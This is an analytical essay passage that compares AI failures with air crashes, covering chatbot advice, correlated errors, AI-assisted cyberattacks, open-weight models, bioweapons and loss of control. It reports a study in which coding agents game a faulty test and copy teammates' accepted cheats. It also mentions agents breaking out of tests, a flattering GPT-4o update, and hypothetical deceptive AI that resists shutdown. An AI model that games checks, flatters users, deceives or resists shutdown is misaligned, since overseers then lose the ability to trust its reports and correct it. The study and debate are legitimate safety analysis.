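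Bad advice from a chatbot usually harms the person who asked for it, but the harm is much harder to notice than a plane crash. If a man stops taking his heart pills because a chatbot told him to and dies six months later, his doctor may never learn about the conversation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, but such a database can include only cases that somebody noticed. This is one reason it is hard to settle Marcus and Bloom's disagreement about whether chatbots' medical mistakes are worse than the alternative.

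Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between transport and social media. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the vehicle was to blame, and the company's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds do, and companies have had less reason to make them safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A chatbot could do both kinds of harm. If it tells someone to eat a poisonous mushroom, the cause will probably be clear. But if it gradually makes lonely people lonelier, researchers may need years to find out.

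Developers can repair a hosted chatbot quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse plainly bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Such sudden changes are easier to notice than faults that have always been there, because users can compare the new behaviour with the old.

### One fault, many users

Suppose 1,000 hospitals ask for advice about the same unusual illness, and that any adviser has a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If each hospital asks a different doctor, and the doctors make their mistakes independently, about ten hospitals will get bad advice, and there is almost no chance that more than 40 will. If they all ask the same chatbot and it gives them all the same answer, there is a 99 per cent chance that no hospital gets bad advice and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

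The expected number of mistakes is ten in both cases, just as the hypothetical technologies A and B had the same expected toll. The chatbot's advantage is that one correction protects every hospital. But the hospitals can't discover the mistake by comparing their answers, because the answers agree.

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns that wrong answer. An agent that couldn't finish the task honestly was supposed to stop and explain why.

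Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments they could open a record of their teammates' work, and what they found there made a large difference:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
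| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and their written reasoning often mentioned the acceptance. A teammate's cheat also shows them how to pass the test, which may be why some agents copied even cheats that had been rejected.

Vaid then put a single cheating agent into networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

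These results matter because companies often use several agents to check one another's work, much as aircraft designers use backup systems. If three agents each had a 7 per cent chance of cheating and acted independently, all three would cheat about once in 2,900 tasks. But suppose that whenever the first agent cheats, the other two see its work marked as accepted, and each then has a 94 per cent chance of copying it. All three would then cheat about once in 16 tasks. A company that assumed independence would underestimate the chance of all three cheating by a factor of about 180.

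The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Every task was a programming problem, and about four fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating in the large networks also stopped when the agents moved to a second problem. Evidence from real use is less clear. OpenAI's agents shared ways to cheat before the attack on Hugging Face, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents who found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

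Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that nobody had marked as accepted or rejected. One warning cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. It therefore seems important to check an agent's work before other agents can build on it.

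### Whether repair keeps up with attacks

In an AI-assisted cyberattack, the AI may do exactly what its user wants, so the failure is society's inability to prevent or withstand the attack. The victims get nothing from the attacker's use of AI and have no chance to refuse it. So far the damage has been limited, but attacks on power grids could be much worse. An attack on Poland's grid in December 2025 could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people if it had succeeded, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

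Two episodes from late 2026 show how well and how badly repair can work. The first began in August, when the security companies Wiz and Calif used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers prepared a fix in secret, but details leaked, so they rushed the fix out on 21 October.

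The fix came quickly, but many people didn't install it. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week later 11.2 million PHP services were running a fixed version and 32.5 million were not. After two weeks, about 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). Both counts of unfixed systems are probably too high, because some suppliers repair PHP without changing its version number. Even so, Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes a computer forensics expert who expects that many devices with PHP built in will never get the fix.

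ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that attackers made millions of attempts, but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed three weeks after the fix was released. One reason is that an attack needs details of the target's memory that are hard to find out remotely. So many of the unpatched servers seem to have escaped because the attack was difficult. An easier attack might have done far more damage before their owners installed the fix.

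The PHP case also counts against the claim that useful technology attracts money and gets repaired. Few programs are more useful than PHP, yet the foundation that maintains it had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Millions of companies benefited from PHP, but each could leave others to pay for its maintenance. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but didn't at first think it was a concern.

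The second episode had no single flaw to fix. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers had combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with automated tools designed to test a company's defences, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems or disabled services.

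The NCSC found that the attackers were using old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that mistakes which might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. People have known for decades how to prevent most of these attacks, but thousands of organisations must each do the work themselves. An aviation regulator can order every airline to make a repair, whereas the NCSC could only urge owners of unpatched PHP systems to consider taking them offline.

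Whether repair is winning depends on the attackers' speed as well as the defenders'. In simple terms,

successful attacks = attempts × share of systems still vulnerable × chance that an attempt on one succeeds

By the figures above, the share of PHP systems still vulnerable fell from about 74 per cent after one week to 63 per cent after two. An 18 per cent rise in attempted attacks over that time would have cancelled the improvement. AI lets attackers make many more attempts with the same resources, so defenders may have to repair systems much faster just to keep the risk from rising.

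A repair can also be incomplete or cause harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that a fix doesn't help if an attacker has already stolen the passwords. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* suggests that several large outages in autumn 2026 happened because companies rushed out updates to stay ahead of attackers.

The columnist Dave Lee is more optimistic. In *PHP vulnerabilities*, he calls the October fix the most significant victory so far for defenders in the age of AI, because they found the flaws before criminals did. He has a point, since it could have been disastrous if criminals had found the same flaws in August. But the November attacks show that finding a weakness first is not enough if its owner does nothing about it.

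### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can correct the model for everyone, switch it off, or block particular users. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

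Once a company has published the weights, it can do none of this. People can copy the files, pass them on and run them on computers that never connect to the internet. If the company finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it or find out who has the old one. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Open models weaken the safeguards on hosted ones too, because someone who loses access to a hosted model can switch to an open one. An article in Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let them do much of the technical work. It argues that the same attacker could now run Qwen 3.6, an open model, on a private computer. Russian hackers are already adapting and retraining open models, according to the NCSC annual review described in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks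 are coming for UK firms*.

Publishing a model can still be acceptable. Open models let hospitals keep patient data on their own computers and let outside researchers study how the models work. Most old chatbots are also too weak for anyone to want to recall them. But a company that publishes weights should be confident about how people could misuse the model over many years, because it can't withdraw the weights later.

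Even a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

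Suppose a hospital starts using AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first. In the first year, the hospital could switch the system off and its nurses would make those decisions again. Ten years later, investigators may have enough data to show that the system neglects certain patients, but most of the nurses who knew how to do the job without it have retired.

People can become attached to a system even faster than that. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a 15-month-old model that it had briefly made too flattering. So many users protested that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. In October 2026 Australia's cyber agency took its own website offline because of the PHP flaws, although the site carried its advice on dealing with them.

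So usefulness makes the last condition harder to meet, as when airlines' reliance on the Boeing 737 MAX made the aircraft expensive to ground. Collingridge therefore preferred technologies that people can cheaply correct or abandon later. For AI, that could mean keeping staff who can do the work without it and practising what to do when it is unavailable.

### Biological weapons

An AI system that helped someone make a contagious biological weapon could cause a disaster very unlike an air crash. Regulators can prevent further crashes of an aircraft type by grounding it, but the disease would keep spreading even after the company had corrected its model or switched it off.

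People disagree about how large the loss could be. Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people) but leaves humanity able to recover. Their examples include engineered pandemics and the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people. Such a loss is bounded only in the sense that there would be survivors to learn from it, which is a poor reason to tolerate it.

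The other dispute is about where to put the defences. Grey and Segerie worry that AI could let one determined person do what used to take a team of experts, which suggests keeping dangerous abilities out of models or restricting who can use them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much, because the model often lacks information about how someone will use its answer. They would rather screen the people who buy the materials.

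Supplier screening and safeguards in hosted models both seem worth having. Screening works even if the attacker uses an open model or no AI at all, but an attacker can avoid it by finding a supplier who doesn't check. Safeguards in a hosted model can stop some people before they reach a supplier.

There is also very little experience to learn from, and near misses can go unnoticed. In 1993 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody became seriously ill. The authorities found out only years later that it had been an attack. If an AI system helps someone with a similar attempt that fails, its developer may not find out.

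### Loss of control

The failures in 2026, when AI agents broke out of their tests, met several of the conditions. The damage was limited, the companies found out what had happened, and they could stop the models and change their procedures. The victims had not agreed to the risk and the companies were slow to notice, but better rules could correct both faults.

A total loss of control over AI would differ from an air crash. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the harm would have no limit, nobody could repair it, and the system would resist any attempt to take it out of use. Copies of the same model might also turn against people together, since they would have the same goals.

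Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers thought in early 2025 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements showed that it would miss.

The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Astronomers had years to measure the asteroid, and nobody was steering it closer while they did. AI companies are building more capable systems before anyone has established how large the risk is, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

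Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous behavior to show up early. If someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything important. This is a good argument about systems that misbehave openly, but a system that hides its intentions could pass every small test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help.

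Whether loss of control of an AI could resemble an air crash depends mainly on whether small, visible failures of the same kind come first. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the failures that matter most will appear only when it is too late.

### Making more failures resemble air crashes

The best reply is that people can make AI meet more of the seven conditions in the table. Early aviation did not meet them all either, and its regulators and engineers spent decades improving the investigations, the records and the rules for grounding aircraft. Supporters of continued AI development can argue that staged release, monitoring and shared defences would do the same for AI.

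Staged release limits how much harm an early fault can do and can give defenders a head start. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a British trial in which government staff used advanced models to look for weaknesses at nine public bodies. The models cost £13,000 to run for a month. Staff fixed every critical weakness they found, and there was no sign that attackers had used any of them.

Shared defences help people who can't or won't repair their own systems. When PHP released its fix, the internet company Cloudflare put filters in front of all its customers' websites, including those of non-paying customers. The filters blocked the known forms of attack even on sites whose owners had done nothing. Britain's NCSC runs a free service that warns organisations about threats to their networks, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the service sent more than 50 million alerts in a year.

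Nobody can recall an open model, but better defences can partly make up for this. If a published model can break into a certain kind of server, people can repair those servers. Better vaccines and earlier detection of new diseases would reduce the harm from a biological attack, whichever model the attacker had used.

The reply is strongest for cyberattacks and bad advice, where most failures are survivable and developers can learn from them. But it depends on someone paying for the defences, and the NCSC warns of a widening gap between organisations that defend themselves with AI and those with weak security. Staged release also helps less if a rival publishes a similar model without waiting. Monitoring is useful only if the developer knows what to look for, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

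Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to protect people from AI that escapes control, since it would have to attack the same networks and power stations as a human criminal. That is plausible while the AI is about as capable as the people and systems defending against it. If it were far more capable, filters and repairs designed for today's attackers would offer much less protection, and people might not get a chance to improve them after the first serious failure.
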